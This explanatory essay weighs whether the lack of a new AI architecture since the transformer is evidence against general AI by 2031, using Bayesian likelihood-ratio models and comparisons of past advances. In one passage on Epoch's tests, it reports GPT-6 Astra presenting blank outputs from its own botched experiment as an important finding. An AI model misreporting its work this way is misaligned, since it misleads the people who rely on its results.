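# Is the lack of a fundamental design breakthrough good evidence against near-term general AI?

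## The argument and the AI systems it concerns

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, including learning kinds of work that are new to it. Researchers, companies and forecasters have long disagreed about how soon anyone will build it. People who expect it early mostly point out that AI systems have improved fast for over a decade and that companies keep spending more on them. Some sceptics think today's systems lack something that refinement cannot supply, so general AI will require a fundamentally new design. Because no such design has appeared, they conclude that general AI is not near. "Near-term" here means between December 2026 and December 2031.

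### The argument in its holders' words

Three posts from 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, contain all the parts of this argument. The earliest, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, lists fourteen reasons for doubt. One is that general AI seems to depend on "deep, fundamental scientific discoveries and breakthroughs". The entry continues, "There is no evidence we're on the cusp of those happening", and ends with the guess that they could take many decades.

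The second post, *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025), adds the claim that there is "essentially no chance" of general AI within seven years. Yarrow Bouchard, a regular critic of early forecasts on the forum, expects something better than today's language models to turn up eventually, but argues that even if someone found it soon, getting from first conception to a working general AI would almost certainly take more than seven years. Commenters disputed the seven-year figure at length.

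In the third post, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, from November 2025, Bouchard (2025) saw no reason to expect the missing knowledge to arrive "suddenly, with no warning or lead up". Bouchard put the chance of general AI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. A note added twenty days later lowered the figure to well under 1 in 5,000 and extended the period to the end of 2034. Both forecasts cover the whole near-term window, which ends in December 2031. The argument does not depend on such extreme odds, since someone could accept every step with moderate confidence and still give general AI a one-in-ten chance by 2031.

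None of the three posts sets the reasoning out in steps. Put in order, it has four premises:

1. General AI needs a design breakthrough that nobody has yet made.
2. If somebody had made it, we would know.
3. Such breakthroughs are rare, and nobody can schedule them.
4. Turning one into general AI takes longer than the five-year window.

A design breakthrough is a new way to build or train an AI system that achieves what refining earlier designs could not. Some of the disagreement arises because people use "breakthrough" for ideas of very different sizes.

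Each premise can fail on its own. Premise 1 is false if refinement and more computing power can turn present designs into general AI, in which case the lack of a breakthrough has no bearing on when it arrives. Premise 2 is false if the decisive idea could already exist unnoticed, either in a little-read paper or inside a company that does not publish its methods. The claim that such ideas are rare is false if big enough ones appear every few years, or if so many people are now looking that one is likely soon. The last premise is false if existing chips, software and money would let developers get from a new idea to general AI in two or three years.

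Let *A* be the number of years until the breakthrough and *L* the number of years from the breakthrough to general AI. The argument uses the rarity of breakthroughs and their slow development together to show that *A* + *L* is more than five. If *L* alone is more than five, the rarity of breakthroughs doesn't matter. If *L* is two, the conclusion depends on whether the breakthrough comes before the end of 2029.

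Bouchard grants that the missing knowledge might come soon or might take much longer than a century, and that nobody can tell which. That is reasonable, but someone who has no idea when a discovery will come can't justify putting the chance of its coming within three years at one in a thousand. Unpredictability supports wide uncertainty, so a forecast close to zero needs other support, and the obvious candidate is a long development time.

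### How today's systems work

The sceptics think the designs of large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are inadequate. A language model is a neural network, a program containing a vast number of adjustable numbers called weights. Text is converted into numbers, each layer of the network multiplies and adds them according to its weights, and the last layer produces a prediction. Training sets the weights automatically. The program makes a prediction, compares it with the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

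The architecture is the network's plan, meaning its parts and how information flows between them. Training changes the weights but not the architecture. Today's leading language models descend from the transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google published in 2017. Its distinctive feature is a mechanism called attention. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the network calculates how relevant every earlier token is and draws information from each in proportion. This lets the network use a noun from several pages back to interpret a pronoun. The transformer can also process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

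Developers have kept modifying the design. The newsletter Latent Space described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as "lightly looped". In a looped network, the signal passes through some of the same layers more than once. Premise 1 depends on whether changes like this count as new designs or as refinements of the old one.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. OpenAI's chief scientist thinks the intelligence comes from this stage. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes the many other techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of using what the training of a predictor has already produced. In reasoning training, which follows, developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or coding tasks. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer,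 and when the answer passes the check, the training process adjusts the weights to make that kind of reasoning more likely. According to Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it get at the knowledge, and the "harness" lets it apply the knowledge. A harness is the ordinary software around a model that, for example, lets it run programs or search files.

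Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a network. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per weight per token, so a network with 100 billion weights that reads 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. "Scaling" means raising this number with bigger networks and more data while keeping the basic design much the same.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model reading from left to right gives "really" a probability of 0.1, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.05, the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00. Their average, about 2.0, is the loss, which some researchers call log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

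Leading companies rarely publish pretraining loss for their own models, but in November 2026 OpenAI released it for 13 of them, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, using text from the company's own code as the test. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

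Loss could fall faster because of more compute, better data, a better architecture or all of them together, and a chart of loss against time doesn't show which. Raschka would like to see the same models plotted against training compute, which would at least separate the effect of more compute from that of other improvements. Loss also measures prediction rather than success at tasks, though Raschka finds that it has matched the perceived quality of models surprisingly well.

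### What would count as general AI

How much these systems lack depends on how general AI is defined. A modest definition is based on economically useful work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, asks whether an AI matches most human experts at most of the intellectual work people do on a computer. He deliberately excludes physical work and dealings with other people, which rules out most whole jobs. By this test, he judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 to be "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning that it was expert in most areas but had gaps in others.

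Bouchard requires a general AI to have every human cognitive ability. It must think, plan, learn and solve problems as people do, and match them in reliability, handling of novelty, originality and how little data it needs. If a person can learn something from one example, the machine must be able to as well. A system that could do every desk job would still fail this standard if it needed a thousand times as much practice as a person to learn each one.

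The plausibility of premise 1 depends on which of the two definitions is used. Under Mollick's, current systems fall short because of a list of weak spots, which the next few versions of the same design might well fix. Under Bouchard's, they lack a way of learning, and it is much easier to believe that only a new idea could provide it. But the more human traits a definition includes, the less it matters to most people that general AI so defined is far off, because a system could transform the economy without meeting it. The definition at the start of this section falls between the two. It requires breadth and the ability to learn new work, but not the ability to learn as efficiently as a person.

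Some people in the industry think the question is already out of date. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Latent Space reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AGI had arrived. Brockman, Mollick and Bouchard could agree on every test result and still each answer the question differently.

### What the strongest models can do in December 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many standard tests into one score. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and recommends it above all for long and difficult tasks. From a single prompt, Mollick had it turn a tiny light-up keyboard into a games console. There were apparently no public instructions for this, so the model read the code of the apps that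 control the keyboard and then wrote six games for it. When asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and produced a working demonstration of a service that tells equipment sellers about public projects before they go out to bid. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compared new models on 206 professional tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they rated it poor at software engineering. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

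The same models still fall short of a competent employee. Epoch AI gave six of them eleven tasks from its own daily work and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and that every piece of work would have gone back for revision. In November the group tested the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra along with four other models, and none met the standard, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

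In the October round, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that call for judgement. In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these blanks as an important finding about the models' abilities. Mollick saw a similar failure when Fable 5.2 rebuilt a famously hard 1941 literature course as a website. The scholarship was sound, but the first version was joyless, and the model did not identify the problem until Mollick complained.

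One of Epoch's tasks comes close to testing the ability Bouchard cares about most, learning from a few examples. Hong and colleagues showed Fable 5.1 many graphics in Epoch's house style and asked for a new one. The model's chart was cluttered, while a human designer's was clean and simple. This is a single case, and the judgment is a matter of taste. However, the group had to drop a simpler chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first try.

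## What counts as a fundamental design breakthrough

People call an AI advance a breakthrough because the idea is new, because it brings a large measured gain, or because the field regards it as a turning point. An advance can pass one of these tests and fail the others, so whether anyone has made a breakthrough lately depends on the test.

### New ideas, large gains and recognition

Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*, an essay from 2025, lists four breakthroughs behind today's language models. Deep neural networks, which have many layers, took off in 2012 when one called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest. Transformers followed in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning training in 2024. The essay says the mechanisms behind all four arguably existed by the 1990s. The reinforcement learning in human feedback and reasoning training, for example, goes back to methods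 from 1992. The new element each time was a source of data: labelled pictures, the web, people's opinions of a model's answers, and programs that can check an answer. The four therefore count as breakthroughs if the test is recognition, but not if it is strict novelty.

AI can improve a lot without a fundamental new design, for example through better filtering of the web pages used for training. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found that better training text has contributed more than better models since 2019. Their 2019 baseline was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025, open collections drew on the whole internet, and some of their makers trained programs to predict which pages would improve a model. Patel and Han call it "naive" to conclude that data engineering produced most of AI's progress in those years, although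 Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most software progress came from data quality.

A new design can also bring no gain. According to Freethink, researchers spent about a year reworking a state-space model, an alternative to the transformer, in hundreds of ways. The final model was about as good as a transformer trained on the same data.

Recognition tends to go to whoever first makes an idea work on a large scale. The Freethink essay credits OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with first proposing training on human feedback. But that paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), traces the method to earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games. Recognition can also come years after the idea, which matters for premise 2.

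### Three levels of change

Advances also differ in how much of the existing design they replace. From largest to smallest, the levels are:

1. A new field of method, such as the move from rules that programmers wrote by hand to deep learning, in which many-layered networks learn from examples.
2. A new architecture within deep learning, such as the move from recurrent networks to transformers. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read.
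3. A new training method on the same architecture, such as rewarding a language model for correct answers.

A radically different way of learning would belong at the first level, even though it concerns training, because how deep learning models learn is much of what makes deep learning a distinct field. Bouchard's complaint is partly about how today's models learn, so the solution could be at any of the three levels.

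Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk and doubts that language models will become general AI, expected in 2023 that general AI would require design breakthroughs. Replying to a reader of his post *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment*, he compared their likely size to the step from fully connected networks to transformers, rather than the step from hand-written rules to deep learning. (In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.) He reasoned that deep learning is already a general way to produce software automatically, and is efficient enough to produce software approaching the complexity of a brain. His comparison skips recurrent networks, the transformer's immediate predecessor, so he may have had in mind a somewhat bigger step than the one researchers took in 2017, though still a change of architecture within deep learning.

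Two years later, in *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Ruthenis was less specific. He wrote that the missing approach might be a slight tweak to the architecture of language models or something completely new that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. The tweak would be a smaller change than the transformer was, and the new approach would probably be a larger one.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made the same comparison. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quotes him as betting that there is another architecture to find that would be as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs, the most common kind of recurrent network. Marcus treats this as a concession that major breakthroughs are needed, but such an architecture could exist without being necessary for general AI.

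*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, arranges AI designs in a family tree and frames the question as how recent a common ancestor general AI will share with today's language models. According to the post, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first general AI may come from within deep learning but outside language models, while Marcus expects deep learning combined with something else. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2*, expects a design that nobody has invented yet but that still belongs to machine learning, the broad family of programs that learn from data. He adds that designs within that family differ enormously, so knowing that a design belongs to it reveals little about how far away the design is.

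### Five advances compared

The transformer only partly passes the novelty test. Researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues removed the recurrence and relied on attention alone in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In a recurrent layer, information from a token 500 positions back must pass through about 500 sequential steps, whereas attention connects the two positions in one step. Their model beat the best earlier English-to-German translation systems by more than two points on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, after three and a half days of training on eight chips.

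The 2022 rule for balancing model size and data is known as Chinchilla, after the model that tested it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few weights and from having too little text. Since compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, a developer with a fixed budget can reduce one of these terms only by increasing the other. An earlier rule held that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as big and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann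 and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute.

Chinchilla's rule of 20 training tokens per weight came from better measurement and involved no new architecture or training method. Developers no longer follow it strictly. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they train small models on far more tokens per weight because small models are cheaper to run.

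Training on human feedback changed what GPT-3 learned to do without changing its architecture. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors write good answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then rank answers that the model produced. They trained a second network to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-3 to produce answers that the second network scored highly. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original with 175 billion.

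Reasoning training likewise did not change the architecture. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek applied it to a language model it had already pretrained. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program scored them, mainly on whether they were right. Training then made each answer more or less likely, depending on how many standard deviations its score was above or below the group's average. If four of the 16 are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Nobody showed the model how to reason, but its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, calls the approach "new (or at least modified)", which seems about right.

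A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into many small networks, the "experts", and sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have a huge number of weights without using most of them on any one token. The idea is older than the transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues compared with an earlier mixture-of-experts system when they introduced it. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues noted that the computational benefits of mixture-of-experts seemed to shrink in very large models, but many leading models now use it.

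The efficiency figures in the table come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), who measured some of them and collected the rest from other studies. A 10× gain means developers need a tenth of the computation to reach the same performance.

| Advance | New idea? | Large measured gain? | Recognition as a breakthrough? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
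| Transformer (2017) | Partly: attention existed, but relying on it alone was new | Yes: about 352× over LSTMs at 2023 computing levels | Yes, almost universal | Architecture |
| Chinchilla rule (2022) | No: a corrected measurement | Moderate: about 3.7× | Among specialists; on neither Freethink's list nor Astral Codex Ten's | Below all three |
| Human feedback (2022) | No: it came from work on robots and games | Yes in usefulness; little or none in pretraining efficiency | Yes, on both lists | Training method |
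| Reasoning training (2024) | Partly: old methods in a new combination | Yes: about 10×, at a higher running cost | Yes, on both lists | Training method |
| Mixture of experts | No: older than the transformer | Small: about 2× | Wide use, but on neither list | A modified architecture |

The claim that there has been no breakthrough since 2017 is true if a breakthrough must be a new architecture that outperforms the transformer, because no published design has displaced it. It is also true if a breakthrough must bring a gain as large as the transformer's. It is false if a tenfold gain or recognition as a breakthrough is enough, because human feedback and reasoning training both came later. The claim is true under the strictest test of novelty, but the transformer fails that test too, so there is no reason to count from 2017.

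People disagree about which advances count as breakthroughs. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, divides the recent past into an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026. Those dates put human feedback and reasoning training in the age of scaling.

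### Raising the bar and lowering it

People can easily keep the claim true by reclassifying each advance after it happens. Someone might say in 2023 that language models need a fundamental new idea before they can work through hard mathematics, then say in 2025 that reasoning training was only engineering because reinforcement learning is decades old. The second statement is a fair description, but it fits the transformer nearly as well. Anyone who applies that standard consistently must conclude that AI got from the translation programs of 2016 to the models of 2026 without a breakthrough. That would be a good reason to doubt premise 1, because it would show that engineering alone can take AI a very long way.

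Sceptics can also raise the bar for a breakthrough before one is announced. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis predicted a stream of apparent breakthroughs that would look solid even to experts and turn out to be "80% hot air". That may be true of many announcements. But a forecaster who plans to dismiss every announcement can't also cite the lack of breakthroughs as evidence, because nothing could have counted as one. Ruthenis does name a result that would count against him, writing that if AI solved mathematics, the rest of his predictions might fail too. Sceptics who rely on the lack of a design breakthrough similarly need to state in advance what would count as one.

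Enthusiasts are more likely to define a breakthrough too loosely. Freethink's examples of useful research include FlashAttention (which makes better use of a chip's memory), speculative decoding (which speeds up a model's answers), and Muon (a new procedure for adjusting weights during training). If each of these is a breakthrough, breakthroughs arrive at least once a year and another will almost certainly come soon. But many improvements of this size have already arrived without producing general AI, so the prospect of one more is weak evidence that general AI is close.

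### The working definition

The argument works only if "breakthrough" means the same thing in all four premises. If a new training method counts, it is fairly plausible that general AI needs another breakthrough, but hard to argue that breakthroughs are rare, because human feedback and reasoning training came only two years apart. If only a new field of method counts, breakthroughs are certainly rare, but few people think general AI needs one. Even LeCun, and Ruthenis in 2023, looked for the missing piece inside deep learning.

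The argument is most likely to succeed with a definition between these extremes. From here on, a design breakthrough means a change at the second level or above (a new architecture or a new field of method) that makes possible what refining earlier designs could not. An architecture counts as new only if it replaces the main way information moves through the network. Mixture-of-experts models and the looped layers of GPT-6 Astra count as refinements because they keep the transformer's basic plan. The state-space model that equalled the transformer doesn't count as a breakthrough either, because it made nothing new possible. A breakthrough can be made mostly of existing techniques, as the transformer was, and it can exist before the field recognises it.

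By this definition, there have been two breakthroughs since 2012, the rise of deep learning and the transformer, and none publicly known in the nine years since the transformer. That supports premise 3 but makes premise 1 harder to defend. Premise 1 is false if general AI requires only a slight tweak to language models, which Ruthenis thinks is possible, or one more training method.

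## When not seeing something is evidence that it is absent or far off

Nobody has publicly made a design breakthrough, in the sense just defined, since the transformer in 2017. How much that should lower the estimated probability that general AI is close depends on how much more likely people would be to have seen a breakthrough by now if it were close than if it were far off. We can calculate the change with Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory.

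### Bayes' rule and a lost letter

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The rule is:

*odds after the observation* = *odds before it* × *likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. If an observation is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

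*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) applies the rule to a lost letter. An assistant puts letters in a desk 80% of the time and elsewhere the other 20%. The desk has eight drawers, each equally likely to hold the letter. Suppose the owner opens four drawers and finds nothing. This result has a probability of one half if the letter is in the desk and is certain if it is elsewhere. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.5, so the odds that the letter is in the desk fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and the probability falls from 80% to 67%. After the owner has found seven of the eight drawers empty, the probability is still one in three, according to Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes*.

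Meanwhile, the chance that the letter is in the very next drawer rises from 10% at the start to 17% after four empty drawers and 33% after seven, because fewer drawers share the remaining probability. Falk and colleagues show the same pattern at a bus stop late in the evening, when the service may already have ended. As the wait goes on, it becomes less likely that any bus is coming, but more likely that one will come in the next five minutes.

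*Hope Function*, a forum post by Gwern, suggests treating AI forecasts the same way, with years in place of drawers. A long wait can make something less likely to come at all without making it less likely to come soon. Suppose someone in 2017 gave an 80% chance to another design breakthrough within 50 years, with every year equally likely. After nine years without one, the chance of a breakthrough by 2067 has fallen to 77%, but the chance of one in the next year has risen from 1.6% to 1.9%.

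That result depends on having a deadline. Without one, each failure also makes success in the following year less likely, though often only slightly. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, treats each year since 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, as an attempt at general AI with a fixed but unknown chance of success. If the chance for the first year was 1 in 300, then 64 years of failure reduce the chance for the next year only to 1 in 364, and the chance of success within 16 years from about 5% to about 4%. The drop is much larger under Laplace's rule, an old formula that gives the first year a 50% chance. Under that rule, the chance of success within 16 years starts at 94% and falls to 20% after 64 years of failure.

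The long failure to build general AI is strong evidence against very confident early forecasts but hardly affects cautious ones. Davidson concluded that anyone who gives general AI much less than a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 must mainly be relying on an expectation, formed before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. He reasoned from the absence of general AI itself, but the same arithmetic applies to a missing breakthrough.

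### How likely people were to see it

Seeing no letter in an open drawer is good evidence that there isn't one, because anyone looking would see it. Fossils are harder to find. If two living species share an ancestor, and evolution is gradual, then animals intermediate between them once existed, and a fossil of one would be good evidence of the shared ancestor. Not finding such a fossil must therefore be evidence against a shared ancestor, but perhaps very weak evidence, since few animals fossilise and people find only some of those fossils. Suppose there could be no intermediates without a shared ancestor. If people had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a fossil of an intermediate that did exist, then finding none multiplies the odds of a shared ancestor by 0.999. If they had a 9 in 10 chance, finding none multiplies the odds by 0.1.

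The inference from a missing fossil assumes that if the ancestor existed, the intermediate animal did too, and that if the animal existed, someone would have found its fossil. Its strength depends on both assumptions. The argument about general AI has the same structure. General AI within five years may not require that someone has already made a breakthrough, and if someone has, the public may not have heard about it.

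The presence of something can also be much stronger evidence than its absence. *Absence of Evidence Is Not Evidence of Absence as a Limit*, another forum post, shows this algebraically for confessions. Suppose guilty suspects are 100 times as likely to confess as innocent ones, so that a confession multiplies the odds of guilt by 100. If half of guilty suspects confess, silence roughly halves the odds. If only 1 in 100 guilty suspects confess, silence barely changes the odds, multiplying them by 0.99. Someone could therefore treat news of a successor to the transformer as strong evidence for near-term general AI and still treat the lack of such news as weak evidence against it.

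Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that people who can't see how to build something are in much the same state of mind whether it is fifty years away or two. For general AI, that would make the likelihood ratio close to 1, so not seeing how to build it would be little evidence that it is far off. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Outsiders are in an even worse position, because the date depends on what the best-informed people know.

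This is a good reason to distrust experts' feelings about how hard a problem is. But two famous surprises aren't enough to show that the ratio is close to 1. To show that, someone would have to compare how often experts saw no way forward shortly before an invention with how often they saw none decades before. If experts are baffled in nearly every case where the invention is far off, but in only half the cases where it is near, their bafflement should halve the odds that it is near.

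Some projects show signs so early that the absence of those signs is nearly decisive evidence that completion is far off. Davidson's example is a large civilisation on Mars. We can safely rule one out for the next few years because people would first have to send many rockets and build smaller settlements, and everyone would know about it. Premises 2 and 4 of the argument amount to the claim that general AI is such a project and that the breakthrough is the sign that would come years ahead.

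People also sometimes treat the absence of something as evidence that it is hidden. Read the Sequences, a site of essays on reasoning, recounts how Earl Warren, later governor of California, told a congressional hearing in February 1942 that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He took it to mean that they were waiting for the right moment. But if there were no saboteurs, there would certainly be no sabotage, and a secret plot could not make its absence any more likely. The lack of sabotage therefore had to count against a plot, at least slightly. Someone who takes public silence about breakthroughs as a sign that a company is hiding one needs to show that the silence would be less likely if there were nothing to hide.

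### A model with three unknowns

To calculate a likelihood ratio for the missing breakthrough, a forecaster has to estimate three quantities:

- *q* is the share of futures with general AI by the end of 2031 that need a further design breakthrough.
- *s* is the share of those breakthrough-dependent futures in which the breakthrough can still come and be put to use in time.
- *v* is the chance that the public would know about the breakthrough if someone had already made it.

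The value of *q* depends on whether current designs lack something essential, *s* depends on how quickly developers could find and exploit a new idea, and *v* depends on whether the idea could be secret or overlooked.

In all other cases, let the chance of seeing no breakthrough be 0.7. The other 0.3 allows for researchers having publicly produced a new architecture by now even though general AI did not need it, or was still a long way off. Then:

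P(none seen | near-term AGI) = 0.7(1 − *q*) + *q*[0.7*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *v*)]

The first term covers futures that need no breakthrough. Inside the square brackets, 0.7*s* covers those in which the breakthrough can still arrive in time. The last product covers those in which someone must already have made it, so that the public would see nothing only if it had stayed hidden or unrecognised. In futures without near-term general AI, the chance of seeing none is simply 0.7, so dividing the whole expression by 0.7 gives the likelihood ratio. With a little rearrangement it becomes:

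*likelihood ratio* = 1 − *q*(1 − *s*)(*v* − 0.3)/0.7

The absence is strong evidence only if *q* and *v* are both high and *s* is low. Because the terms multiply, one weak premise is enough to make the whole argument weak.

Two imaginary forecasters both start at 30%, a figure chosen only for illustration. The moderate one sets *q* at 0.5, *s* at 0.5 and *v* at 0.8. The sceptical one sets *q* at 0.95, *s* at 0.1 and *v* at 0.95. The table starts with 10,000 imagined futures for each forecaster, then keeps only those in which nobody has seen a breakthrough by December 2026.

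| Kind of future | Moderate, at the start | Moderate, none seen | Sceptical, at the start | Sceptical, none seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI by 2031, no breakthrough needed | 1,500 | 1,050 | 150 | 105 |
| General AI by 2031, breakthrough can still come | 750 | 525 | 285 | 200 |
| General AI by 2031, breakthrough already made | 750 | 150 | 2,565 | 128 |
| No general AI by 2031 | 7,000 | 4,900 | 7,000 | 4,900 |
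| Forecast for general AI by 2031 | 30% | 26% | 30% | 8% |

The likelihood ratio is 0.82 for the moderate forecaster and 0.21 for the sceptical one, so the same evidence shifts the moderate forecaster's estimate by four percentage points and the sceptical forecaster's by 22.

The sceptical result depends on all three estimates. If the sceptic lowers *q* to 0.5 and keeps the rest, the forecast falls only to 20%. Raising *s* to 0.5 instead gives 19%, and lowering *v* to 0.8 gives 14%. Lowering the forecast from 30% to 1 in 1,000, the higher of Bouchard's two figures, would take a ratio of about 0.002, which would require *q*, *v* and 1 − *s* all to be above 99.7%. Bouchard did not start from 30% and has other reasons for doubt, but the lack of a breakthrough could not lower the forecast that far by itself unless the premises were almost certain.

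*q* covers only futures in which general AI arrives by 2031. General AI is more likely to arrive that soon if it needs no breakthrough, so *q* is lower than the overall probability that a breakthrough is needed, and it is easy to set too high. Suppose someone is 90% confident in premise 1, that a breakthrough is needed, and gives general AI by 2031 a 5% chance if so and a 50% chance if not. Of 1,000 futures, 45 have general AI by 2031 that needed a breakthrough and 50 have general AI by 2031 that did not, so this person's *q* should be 45 out of 95, or 47%.

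The model's figure of 0.7 is a guess, but the results don't depend on it much. The two forecasts are 27% and 9% with 0.5, and 26% and 8% with 0.9. Applying the same figure to every other kind of future is a bigger assumption, because a field on its way to general AI might produce new architectures more often than one that is stuck.

The model also allows for only one missing breakthrough. If general AI needs several, *s* should be lower, possibly much lower. Davidson applied Laplace's rule, assuming that researchers have been trying to meet each requirement since 1956. He got a 20% chance of general AI by 2036 with one requirement left, 4% with two, and 0.8% with three. This treats the requirements as independent, which he considers an aggressive assumption because an idea that meets one might well help with the others.

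Finally, the model assumes that people have either seen a breakthrough or not, but in practice they might see one and argue for years about whether it counts. Also, if *v* is below 0.3, the ratio rises above 1, so the absence of a breakthrough becomes evidence that general AI is near. This resembles Warren's reasoning, but it isn't necessarily a mistake here. If the decisive ideas were nearly always secret, and breakthroughs were more often public in futures without near-term general AI, the absence of a public breakthrough would be slightly more likely when general AI was near, though few people think secrecy is that complete.

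### Counting the same absence twice

A forecaster can misuse the model by starting from a probability that already accounts for the lack of a breakthrough. Suppose someone gives general AI by 2031 a 10% chance because they believe it needs a breakthrough and know that nobody has announced one. If they then find the argument from the missing breakthrough convincing and apply the sceptical ratio of 0.21, their forecast drops to 2%, although they have learned nothing new.

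To avoid this, the starting figure has to be the forecast of someone who does not yet know whether there has been a breakthrough. Davidson did something similar for the absence of general AI by imagining a person who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI research and that nobody had yet built general AI. Even then, it is hard to set aside what one knows. Davidson favoured a starting chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year, and then lowered it to reflect the years of failure. In the comments on *Report on Semi-Informative Priors for AI Timelines*, the forum post that introduced his work, he granted that knowing about the failure might have influenced that range. If so, the range was too low.

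The sceptical case above has a similar problem. In 2,565 of its 3,000 early-AI futures, somebody has already made the breakthrough. Only someone who didn't know what had happened in AI could start from that split, which rules out anyone following the field in December 2026. If a sceptic's considered forecast today is 30%, it almost certainly already takes the lack of a breakthrough into account, so lowering it to 8% for that reason would count the same evidence twice.

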